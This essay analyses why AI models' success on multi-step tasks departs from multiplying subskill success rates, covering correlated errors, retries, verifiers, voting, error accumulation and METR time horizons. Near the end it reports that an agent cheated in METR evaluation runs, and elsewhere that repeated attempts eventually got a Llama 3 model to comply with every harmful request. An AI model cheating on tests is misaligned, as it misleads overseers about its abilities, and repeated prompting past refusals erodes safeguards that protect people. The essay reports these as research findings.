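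The suddenness of the jump depends on how steeply c rises, but there is better evidence that c rises late than that it rises steeply. Zhang and colleagues' network began to succeed on new combinations long after it had mastered the practiced ones, but its success then climbed steadily. The image generator that could already draw blue shapes needed about 20 more epochs before it could draw a small blue triangle, and that score rose suddenly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a possible start to the rise in c with scale. The models had to find a person's year of birth by way of someone born in the same year, choosing among three people. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training scored above chance, at about 50% against 33%, and even that advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt contained extra text.

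Reinforcement learning could make the rise steeper. Kong and colleagues derive how strongly it reinforces a useful step that a model already takes in a share q of its attempts:

$$\text{learning signal} \propto q(1-q)$$

If the step is combining the model's skills and q is 0.001, the signal is about 250 times weaker than when q is 0.5. Even at a constant rate of training, progress would be too small to notice for a long time and then speed up.

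Measuring the subskills can't show when this will happen, but rare successes on the whole task might. In the example, a test with enough attempts would show c rising from 0.01% to 1% well before the ability looked useful, and repeated sampling of the kind Hu and colleagues used can detect rates that low. Looking inside the network is less certain to give warning. Zhang and colleagues measured whether their network represented the same thing in the same way in different contexts, which it needed to do to combine facts, but this measure rose at the same time as success on new combinations.

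A change in how people use a model can also raise c suddenly. Adding a second call, with no further training, took the digit skills from almost never working together to almost always working together. A plot of one-call accuracy against scale would not have shown that the model could already combine these skills with two calls.

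## When subskills succeed and fail together

A model that combines its subskills perfectly can still depart from the product rule if those subskills are correlated, meaning that they tend to succeed and fail on the same items, like reading and calculation in the word-problem example. The model then succeeds at the composite task more often than the rule predicts, and the task's capability curve is usually flatter. People also call subskills correlated when they improve together as models grow. In that case, the rule can still hold exactly, and the curve is steeper than if the subskills had improved one after another.

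### The limits under any dependence

Two limits hold however the subskills depend on one another:

$$\max\left(0,\; p_1 + \dots + p_n - (n-1)\right) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

The upper limit holds because a task can't succeed more often than its weakest subskill. The lower limit comes from adding up the failure rates, as in Arora and Goyal's argument about groups of skills. The table shows both limits for a task with ten equally reliable subskills.

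| Success rate of each subskill | Lowest possible success | Success if independent | Highest possible success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 0% | 11% | 80% |
| 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |

Suppose a task needs ten subskills, and a model performs each one correctly on 90% of the items. The model completes the whole task 90% of the time if all ten subskills fail on the same tenth of the items, but never if each fails on a different tenth. The second case could occur on a test where every question contains exactly one of ten traps, each affecting a different subskill, and the model gets every trap wrong.

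Dependence between subskills can greatly lower the scale at which success on the whole task reaches 50%, but can raise it only a little. With ten subskills, whole-task success reaches 50% when each subskill is at 93% if they are independent, at 50% if they always fail together, and at 95% in the worst case, where no two fail on the same attempt. If each subskill follows the logistic curve, the worst case needs only about 1.4 times as much scale as independence, while the best case needs about one-fourteenth as much.

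The limits also hold for averages over many items, so they help identify a composition gap. After fine-tuning on single skills, the LLaMA-2 model in the Skill-Mix experiments scored 87% on one skill at a time. If it had stayed that reliable on each skill when a task needed two, it would have succeeded on at least 74% of pairs, whatever the correlation. It succeeded on 15%, so it must have become worse at the individual skills when it had to use them together.

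### Easy items and hard items

A mix of easy and hard items also creates correlation between subskills, even when difficulty varies less than in the first section's example. Suppose a task has ten subskills, and each works every time on the easy half of the items and 80% of the time on the hard half. Each subskill averages 90%, so the product rule predicts 35% success. But the model actually completes all the easy items and 11% of the hard ones, or 55% overall.

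The correlation behind this large error is small. Across all items, the correlation between any two subskills is only 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. A test of two subskills at once would give 82% instead of the predicted 81%, and getting the margin of error down to one point would take more than 5,000 items. If p̄ is the average success rate and σ its standard deviation across items, then:

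$$\text{average of } p^n \approx \bar{p}^{\,n}\left(1 + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\bar{p}^2}\right)$$

The approximation, which gives 54% here, works while the second term in the brackets is fairly small. That term grows roughly as the square of the number of subskills, so a correlation whose effect is too small to notice with two subskills can matter a great deal with ten.

To see the effect on a capability curve, suppose ten subskills follow the logistic curve, but half the items need 100 times as much scale as the other half. In the table, a scale of 1 is where the subskills' average success rate is 50%.

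| Scale | Average subskill | Product rule applied to the average | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 10 | 75% | 5% | 45% |
| 100 | 95% | 62% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 95% |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes nearly an 800-fold increase in scale, but multiplying the averages predicts only a 32-fold increase. The predicted curve starts rising much too late and then climbs much too steeply. On any single item, though, the rise takes only a 24-fold increase.

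Multiplying the subskills' average success rates gives too high an estimate if the items that are hard for one subskill are easy for another. Suppose two subskills average 90%, and each is perfect on the half of the items where the other works 80% of the time. Multiplying the averages gives 81%, but the model completes only 80% of the items. When the traps never overlap, as in the earlier example, the model can fail every item.

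### Common causes

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event, such as a power cut, disables several parts at once. Similarly, a language model that misreads the question could get every later step wrong.

Let s be the chance that no shared problem occurs, and r the chance that each subskill then works. In separate tests, each subskill succeeds with probability sr, but the whole task succeeds with probability:

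$$P = s\,r^n$$

The product rule gives (sr)ⁿ, which counts the shared problem n times. Suppose ten subskills each score 90% and a misreading ruins all ten on 5% of attempts. Then r is 94.7% and P is 55%, while the product rule predicts 35%. The predictions for the robot tests in the previous section also counted a shared action more than once.

If the shared part improves last, it also determines the shape of the curve, because once r is close to 1, P is almost equal to s, so the task behaves as if it had a single subskill.

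The misreading example and the earlier one with easy and hard items both give 55%, so telling them apart takes at least two attempts per item. Both attempts succeed 31% of the time if misreadings happen at random, but 51% of the time if the items differ in difficulty, because the easy half always succeeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses this kind of comparison on repeated runs by AI agents, and cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

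### Sixteen right answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, repeatedly tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if they answered all four versions correctly every time.

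In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), being right every time on a family means giving 16 correct answers, four to each of its four questions. If errors were independent, a model that is right 96% of the time would do this on 52% of families, and one that is right 98% of the time would do it on 72%. All five models scored higher than this, with the lowest at 80.5%.

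The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get 70% of families entirely right. Depending on how the errors were related, that figure could be anywhere from 65% to 98%. It was 92.4%, so the errors must have been heavily concentrated. The model averaged about 0.35 errors per family of 16 answers, but only 7.6% of families had any errors, and those families averaged about 4.6 wrong answers each. Independent errors would have affected 30% of families, with about 1.2 wrong answers in each.

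A model that was perfect on 92.4% of families and right 71% of the time on the others would produce almost the same scores. The real pattern is probably messier, and the other 7.6% is only about ten families. Still, in Kelly and colleagues' tests, each of the top five models succeeded on every family at least once in four attempts.

Some of this concentration probably comes from shared causes. Each family tests one narrow ability, so a model that misjudges positions in one picture is likely to do the same in similar ones. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the two most common types of error were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

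How the researchers chose the questions may also matter. They wrote each family around a question that at least one of five slightly older models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Newer models may have overcome most of those weaknesses and kept a few, which would concentrate their errors further. Because of this selection, the scores are also a poor guide to how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so people would also fail many families under the 16-answer rule unless their errors were concentrated too.

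Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. If the steps are independent, this happens at 17 steps with 96% accuracy and at 35 with 98%. Astra's 92.4% doesn't refute the warning, because a family repeats one kind of question, while a real task may involve 16 unrelated steps. If each step came from a different family chosen at random, the weak spots would be spread over many more tasks, and the 70% predicted by assuming independence would be the better forecast.

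### Subskills that improve together

Correlation across models depends on whether subskills improve at the same scale, rather than whether they fail on the same items. If ten independent subskills all follow the same logistic curve, success on the composite task rises from 10% to 90% over a 24-fold increase in scale. If each subskill instead needs ten times as much scale as the one before, the same rise takes about a 53-fold increase, because the task mostly follows the last subskill to improve. That subskill would take an 81-fold increase by itself. Hu and colleagues describe a related effect in their proof that steps of different speeds slow progress relative to their scaling law.

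When subskills improve one after another, their average success rate is also a misleading measure of performance on the whole task. In the same example, when the ninth subskill succeeds half the time, the ten average 85%, but the whole task succeeds only 4% of the time. If all ten succeeded 85% of the time, the whole task would succeed about 20% of the time. For a given average, a task with independent subskills succeeds most often when they are all equally good.

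To find out which pattern is closer to how real models improve, researchers have used factor analysis, a method from psychology that looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Models that score well on one benchmark do tend to score well on others. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one general factor explained 75% of the variation in scores on ten benchmarks among 156 language models. In an earlier analysis, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), the general factor explained 66%, compared with 40% to 50% in human intelligence tests. According to that paper, the benchmarks' similarity to one another may have inflated the number.

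The highest figure, 90%, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers only five benchmarks and 19 models. The same paper found almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. That could be a fluke, because some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) identified three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. The three were related, with comprehension correlating at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modeling, according to a review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that a single factor fit well but didn't fully explain how strongly results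 on math questions from different tests correlated. After allowing for that factor, models that did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

Even when a general factor explains 75% of the variance in scores, a weak subskill can still hold back the rest. The other 25% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation half as large as that of the scores. If a task needed ten subskills that varied like these benchmarks, and the leftover differences were independent and followed a bell curve, a model's weakest subskill would on average be about 0.8 standard deviations below its general level. If the general factor explained 90%, the gap would still be about half a standard deviation.

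The general factor also differs from scale. In the 2023 analysis that found 66%, the number of parameters explained only about 25% of the variation in the factor, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Two subskills could therefore be closely correlated across models even if both were only loosely related to model size.

A strong factor also doesn't mean that subskills reach a useful level at the same scale. Correlation doesn't depend on differences in level, so if every model scores 40 points lower on one subskill than on another, the two are still perfectly correlated. The lower one will limit performance on a task that needs both. Factor analysis of total scores can't show whether a model's errors fall on the same items, because each total averages over the items.

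## Retries, checking and alternative routes to a solution

The product rule gives the chance of success on one attempt, but people who use AI systems can often try more than once. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole task on 11% of attempts. After a failure, the model could start over or repeat only the step that went wrong.

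Putting the product rule into the formula for pass@K, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts, gives:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p^n)^K$$

Ten attempts raise success from 11% to 68%.

If the model can make up to R tries at each step, a step fails only if all R tries fail. The whole task still needs every step:

$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^R\right)^n$$

Allowing up to two tries per step gives a 66% chance of success, almost the same as ten whole attempts, and allowing up to three gives 92%. Retrying individual steps also takes far less work. If errors are found only at the end of an attempt, and the model stops once it succeeds, the ten whole attempts take about 63 steps of work on average. Allowing two tries per step takes about 10, and allowing three takes about 12. Reaching 92% by starting over would require up to 23 attempts.

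*On Component Redundancy Versus System Redundancy for a k-out-of-n System* (2017) proves a more general version of this result. It shows that spare parts improve reliability more than spare machines when a machine needs at least k of its n parts to work. A chain of necessary steps is the case where k equals n. Two tries per step work better than two whole attempts because a whole attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds in that same attempt. For the ten-step task, two whole attempts give a 20% chance of success, compared with 66% for two tries per step.

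The advantage of retrying individual steps over retrying the whole task grows with the length of the task. If a task has 100 steps, each with an 80% chance of success, a model would need about 3.4 billion attempts at the whole task to have an even chance of completing it. Allowing up to four tries at each step would give it an 85% chance of completing the task in one run.

### What retries do to the capability curve

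The table assumes that each step follows the logistic curve, with a scale of 1 where it works half the time.

| Method, ten steps | Step success rate at the midpoint | Scale at the midpoint | Increase in scale from 10% to 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 93% | 13.9 | 24-fold |
| Ten whole attempts | 76% | 3.2 | 3.4-fold |
| Up to two tries per step | 74% | 2.9 | 7.3-fold |
| Up to three tries per step | 59% | 1.5 | 5.1-fold |

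Retries move the midpoint to a smaller scale and make the curve steeper, mostly near the top. Once a step is fairly reliable, a tenfold increase in scale cuts the failure rate of a single try to about a tenth of what it was. The chance that two tries both fail is the square of that rate, so the same increase cuts it to about a hundredth.

Retries don't steepen the curve when it is plotted against the success rate of each step. The transition width is 0.20 with one attempt, 0.22 with ten attempts at the whole task, 0.35 with two tries per step, and 0.37 with three tries per step.

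On a ten-step task, ten attempts at the whole task and two tries at each step reach a 50% chance of success at similar per-step success rates. At lower per-step rates, the results differ a lot. If each try at a step works half the time, the chance of completing the task is 1% with ten whole attempts, 6% with two tries per step, and 26% with three.

### How sampling can widen the composition gap

Researchers sometimes measure pass@K for each part of a task and for the whole. It is tempting to multiply the parts' scores to predict the score for the whole, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove that this prediction is too high. Let a and b be the chances of solving two independent parts in one attempt. For K of at least 2:

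$$1-(1-ab)^K < \left[1-(1-a)^K\right]\left[1-(1-b)^K\right]$$

If a task has two parts and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of solving each part, two attempts give a 44% chance of success when a single attempt has to solve both parts. The chance rises to 56% when one attempt can solve the first part and another the second.

When both parts are hard, 1 − (1 − a)^K is close to Ka. The left side is then about Kab and the right side about K²ab, so their ratio is about 1/K. Suppose the model solves each part 1% of the time. With ten attempts, it solves the whole task 0.1% of the time, while the parts' scores multiply to 0.9%. With 1,000 attempts, it almost always solves each part at least once, but it solves the whole task only 9.5% of the time. This looks like a composition gap of 90 percentage points, even though the model combines the two parts perfectly. Many more attempts would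 close the gap.

The milestone tests in harder mathematics had the same problem, because they counted a milestone as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. To make a fair prediction, one multiplies the single-attempt rates and then applies the pass@K formula to the product.

The proof assumes that each part is as easy inside the whole task as it is alone. A weaker result holds without assuming this or independence. In any set of attempts at the whole task, the chance that at least one attempt solves every part can't exceed the chance that at least one solves a given part.

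### Why the gains slow down

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models make up to 10,000 attempts at each math or programming problem. They cite AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests, which was still improving at a million attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

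That second gain is large, but 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of the problems if each had the same 0.02% chance. As with the math problems that the Pythia models attempted, the hardest problems keep the average down. After K attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/K. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^b for small x, then the unsolved share falls in proportion to K^(−b) for large K. The reverse is also true under mild conditions.

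The power-law pattern did not hold when researchers repeatedly tried to get a version of Llama 3 to comply with harmful requests. The model's resistance fell faster than any power law because every request worked within the allowed number of attempts, so no extremely hard requests slowed the average decline.

The product rule can create such a group. Suppose every step in an item has the same success rate p, and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. The share of items on which pⁿ is below x is then x^(1/n), so b is 1/n. Doubling the number of attempts halves the unsolved share for a one-step task, but a ten-step task needs about 1,000 times as many attempts for the same reduction. Retrying individual steps avoids this slowdown, because doubling the tries per step roughly halves the unsolved share once that share is small.

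Retries don't help with an item that requires a subskill the model lacks. Suppose that, in the ten-step task, each step has a 10% chance of being impossible for the model and otherwise works 89% of the time. Each step still succeeds 80% of the time on average, and one attempt at the whole task still succeeds 11% of the time. But three tries per step raise that to only 34%, instead of 92%, and no number of tries can raise it above 35%.

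Liu and colleagues found that retries helped greatly on one arithmetic task and not at all on another. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. It solved no base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits within 32 attempts. More attempts might have produced a success, but Brown and colleagues found that none of the Pythia models solved any of their programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

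In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, models had to solve two unrelated math problems in one answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 36.8% of the pairs with eight attempts and only 38.4% with 128. It may have failed on some pairs just because both solutions had to fit within 10,240 tokens.

### Recognizing errors

Retries help only if something can tell a right result from a wrong one. A program that checks formal proofs can do this almost perfectly, but most tasks have no such checker. Brown and colleagues tested retries on 128 competition math problems. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the best method of choosing an answer without access to the solutions got 40.5% of problems right with 100 attempts and only 41.4% with 10,000.

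Suppose that, in the ten-step task, a checker accepts every right result and 10% of the wrong ones. With three tries per step, the chance of getting all ten steps right is then 74%. Because 2.4% of the results the checker accepts are wrong, even unlimited tries can't raise that chance above 78%.

Liu and colleagues derive a general guarantee. If the checker rejects at most a share r of tries, and at most a share e of the results it accepts are wrong, then:

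$$P \ge \left[(1-r^R)(1-e)\right]^n$$

More tries shrink r^R but leave e unchanged. To guarantee 90% success on a task with 100 steps, no more than about one accepted result in 950 can be wrong. (A system that can repair earlier mistakes may manage with a less accurate checker.)

One proposed way to avoid starting over is to save each intermediate result that passes a check and retry only from the last saved result. In one example, a task has 100 steps, a checker rejects half of all tries, and one in 5,000 accepted results is wrong. With up to 12 tries per step, the task succeeds more than 95% of the time and takes fewer than 200 tries on average.

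The experiments don't test this guarantee, because the second problem in each pair didn't depend on the first and was scored regardless of whether the first answer was right. Four DeepSeek models averaged 36% on the second problem when they had no information about the first, 57% when the prompt included an answer to the first, and 58% when it also included the reasoning. The prompts also gave different instructions, which may account for much of the 21-point difference between the first two results.

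A checker's approval is also less reliable when the model is weak, because more of the results it checks are wrong. If each step works only half the time, the checker that accepts 10% of wrong results limits success on the ten-step task to 39%, compared with 78% before. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this pattern in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They accepted any program that passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much more thorough set. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the first set and fail the second. Some models, even with unlimited retries, couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

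They also assigned a penalty to each undetected bug. Problems that take many attempts tend to be the hardest, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero.

A model can also check its own work. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a model attempts a task several times in parallel, then compares the attempts and picks one. On part of BrowseComp, a test of web research, this achieved about 70% of the improvement that always picking the best of three attempts would have brought.

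### Undoing a failed step

To retry a step, a system has to return to its state before the mistake. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made in the outside world. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Others have an acceptable remedy, such as a refund, and some can't be undone.

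Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether an action worked. If a payment service doesn't respond, trying again might pay the bill twice. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the action didn't happen, if repeating it has no further effect, or if the service removes duplicates.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its working environment to a saved point, and keeps a record of what went wrong. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), describes rollback as the rarest capability it examined, and finds that undoing external effects such as payments and deletions is rarer still.

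One irreversible step can greatly reduce the chance of completing a task. The success rate falls from 92% to 74% if one of the ten steps allows only one try while the other nine still allow three.

### Voting at every step

If no checker is available, a system can ask the model the same question several times and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose the only alternative to the right answer is one wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The result is a sequence that the wrong answer wins. The first sequence contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. If v is the chance that the right answer wins the vote, then:

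$$\frac{v}{1-v} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$$

Requiring a lead of k votes raises the odds of getting a step right to the power k. If the model gets a step right 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and a lead of three votes makes them 64 to 1. The ten-step task then succeeds 86% of the time and takes about 48 calls to the model. With a perfect checker and up to three tries per step, it succeeds 92% of the time and takes about 12 calls.

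On a logistic curve, the odds of getting a step right are proportional to scale. If voting cubes those odds, success on the ten-step task rises from 10% to 90% over a 2.9-fold increase in scale instead of a 24-fold one. But if p, the chance of getting a step right, is below 50%, voting makes the result worse.

Meyerson and colleagues used the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. If a model makes one error in 1,000 moves, its chance of finishing without voting is effectively zero. Requiring a two-vote lead would raise that chance to 35%, and a three-vote lead would raise it to 99.9%. The lead required for a given success rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

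Meyerson and colleagues asked a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for one move per call and accepted a move only when it led by three votes. They discarded answers that were too long or wrongly formatted, since these were more likely to contain mistakes. The system completed all the moves without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt supplied the full strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. For each move, it needed only the positions of the disks and the previous move, and its answers could be compared for an exact match. The moves were about equally easy, and the right answer was nearly always the most likely one. Errors were also nearly independent. When the researchers tested the model twice on 10,000 random moves, it never failed on the same move both times. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) likewise finds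 that failures on a version of the puzzle are consistent with small random errors accumulating.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried voting on a puzzle less suited to it, Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces have to swap places. Most moves were easy, but on a few of them the models were wrong more than half the time. With 11 pieces on each side, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 12, voting raised the rate only from zero to 16%.

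Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its first votes disagreed, so that a bad move might lead to a visible contradiction. This raised success with 12 pieces to 56%, but it wouldn't catch a mistake that all the first votes agreed on. Different models tended to struggle with different moves, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models could help.

Each extra vote also adds less when attempts make similar errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight votes whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent ones. By the formula in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), even an unlimited number would be worth 3.3. This limit doesn't apply to pass@K, because one right attempt is enough if a checker can find it.

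### More than one way to succeed

All of these repairs keep the same list of necessary steps. Some tasks have several possible solutions, each with its own list. If there are m independent routes, with success rates P₁ to Pₘ, the task fails only if every route fails:

$$P = 1 - (1-P_1)(1-P_2)\cdots(1-P_m)$$

When a task has several independent routes to a solution, the model fails only if every route fails. The probabilities of failure therefore multiply, and the success rate starts to rise earlier. With one ten-step route, a test that can detect success rates of 1% or higher first detects success when each step works 63% of the time. With ten such routes, it first detects success when each step works 50% of the time.

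For equally good routes, the formula is the same as for repeated whole attempts, but the two differ when a subskill is missing. In the example where each step had a 10% chance of being impossible, no number of retries could raise the success rate above 35%. A second route with ten different steps raises that limit to 58%, and a third raises it to 72%.

Alternative routes also shorten the time it takes to learn a task in the waiting-time model, where each missing subskill has a 1% chance of arriving at every training step. A route opens when its last subskill arrives, and the task becomes possible when the first route opens. With one ten-subskill route, half of all training runs can do the task by step 269. With ten separate routes of that length, half can do it by step 143, and the transition width shrinks from 296 steps to 91. The competing circuits that Hu and colleagues proposed would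 be alternative routes inside a single network.

Math problems can often be solved in several ways. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses a list of 55 known strategies for 20 problems, nearly three per problem. But most strategies for a problem still require the model to read it correctly and do the algebra. If all the strategies share a step that works with probability s, the model's chance of solving the problem can't exceed s, however many strategies there are.

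Asking a model to use different strategies may not make its errors different enough. *Model Capability Dominates* tested this on competition mathematics by giving each voter its own approach, such as trying small cases first or working backward from the answer. Varying the approach didn't solve the problem of correlated errors.

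## Long chains of steps and the length of task an AI agent can finish

The million moves of the Towers of Hanoi are an extreme case of a task made of many similar steps. For such tasks, the product rule links reliability to length. Suppose each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is:

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

Setting P to one-half and solving for n gives the length that a model finishes half the time:

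$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{0.69}{e}$$

A model with a 1% error rate per step finishes a 69-step task half the time. With a 0.5% error rate, it finishes 138 steps half the time, and with a 0.1% error rate, 693 steps. Raising the success rate of each step by only 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, therefore lets the model finish tasks ten times as long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a test of single steps can make progress seem to slow down while the length of task an agent can finish keeps growing exponentially. If the length an agent can finish half the time starts at one step and doubles five times, its success rate on each step rises by less each time, from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%.

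The length of task a model can finish also depends on how reliable the result has to be. With a 1% error rate per step, a model can manage 69 steps at 50% reliability, 22 at 80%, 10 at 90% and one at 99%.

If the success rate on each step follows the logistic curve, the error rate is almost inversely proportional to scale once the step is fairly reliable. The length of task that a model finishes half the time then grows in proportion to scale, without a jump. Someone who tested the same models only on 1,000-step tasks would still see the success rate stay flat for a long stretch and then rise.

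### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep going when each step is easy. They gave each model a list of 100 common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge.

In the main test, models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. The first turn was probably easier than the rest, because the total started at zero and the model only had to look up a number. In separate tests, models were almost perfect at looking up numbers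 and at adding pairs of them, so most of the errors came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

Accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. With a fully correct record, smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so the growing length of the text was one cause. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost no such drop. But when the researchers put wrong answers into the record, accuracy on turn 100 fell even in these models, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. One possible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

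Self-conditioning breaks the formula's assumption that steps are independent, but it doesn't lower the chance of a perfect run, because it only takes effect after an error, when the run is already imperfect. The chance of a perfect run depends only on how likely the agent is to get each step right when all earlier steps were right.

For example, suppose a model gets 99% of steps right until its first error and 80% after that. Its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 37%. Its average accuracy on the hundredth step is only 87%, because most runs contain an error by then. Multiplying the average accuracies of all 100 steps would give a chance of about 0.02% for a perfect run, instead of 37%.

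Self-conditioning does more harm when a task allows mistakes to be repaired, since an agent that keeps repeating a mistake won't repair it. Sinha and colleagues read published failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that it is hard to say objectively which steps in such tasks are correct.

Earlier mistakes in the record did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they were trained by reinforcement learning, or because the record left out their earlier reasoning. Showing a non-reasoning model only the last few turns also helped. Asking models to recheck their previous answers gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

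Reasoning also let models do many steps in one turn. The researchers looked for the longest list of words whose numbers a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Among models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, these lengths would mean roughly one error per 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps, or per-step success rates of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%. Single-step tests would hardly distinguish these models.

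### Measuring length in human time

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The approach comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), a study that timed skilled people on tasks that AI agents also attempted. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

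A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A set of short tasks also doesn't count as a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and that this had been doubling every seven months. The table shows later values from METR's data file as of October 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values with their 95% confidence intervals.

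| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

METR's fit to models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days. The intervals are wide partly because few of the tasks are long. Only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR more often has to estimate how long people take on the longest tasks instead of measuring it.

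Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. According to Metavert, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours if METR counts runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times, as large as the usual differences between people, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

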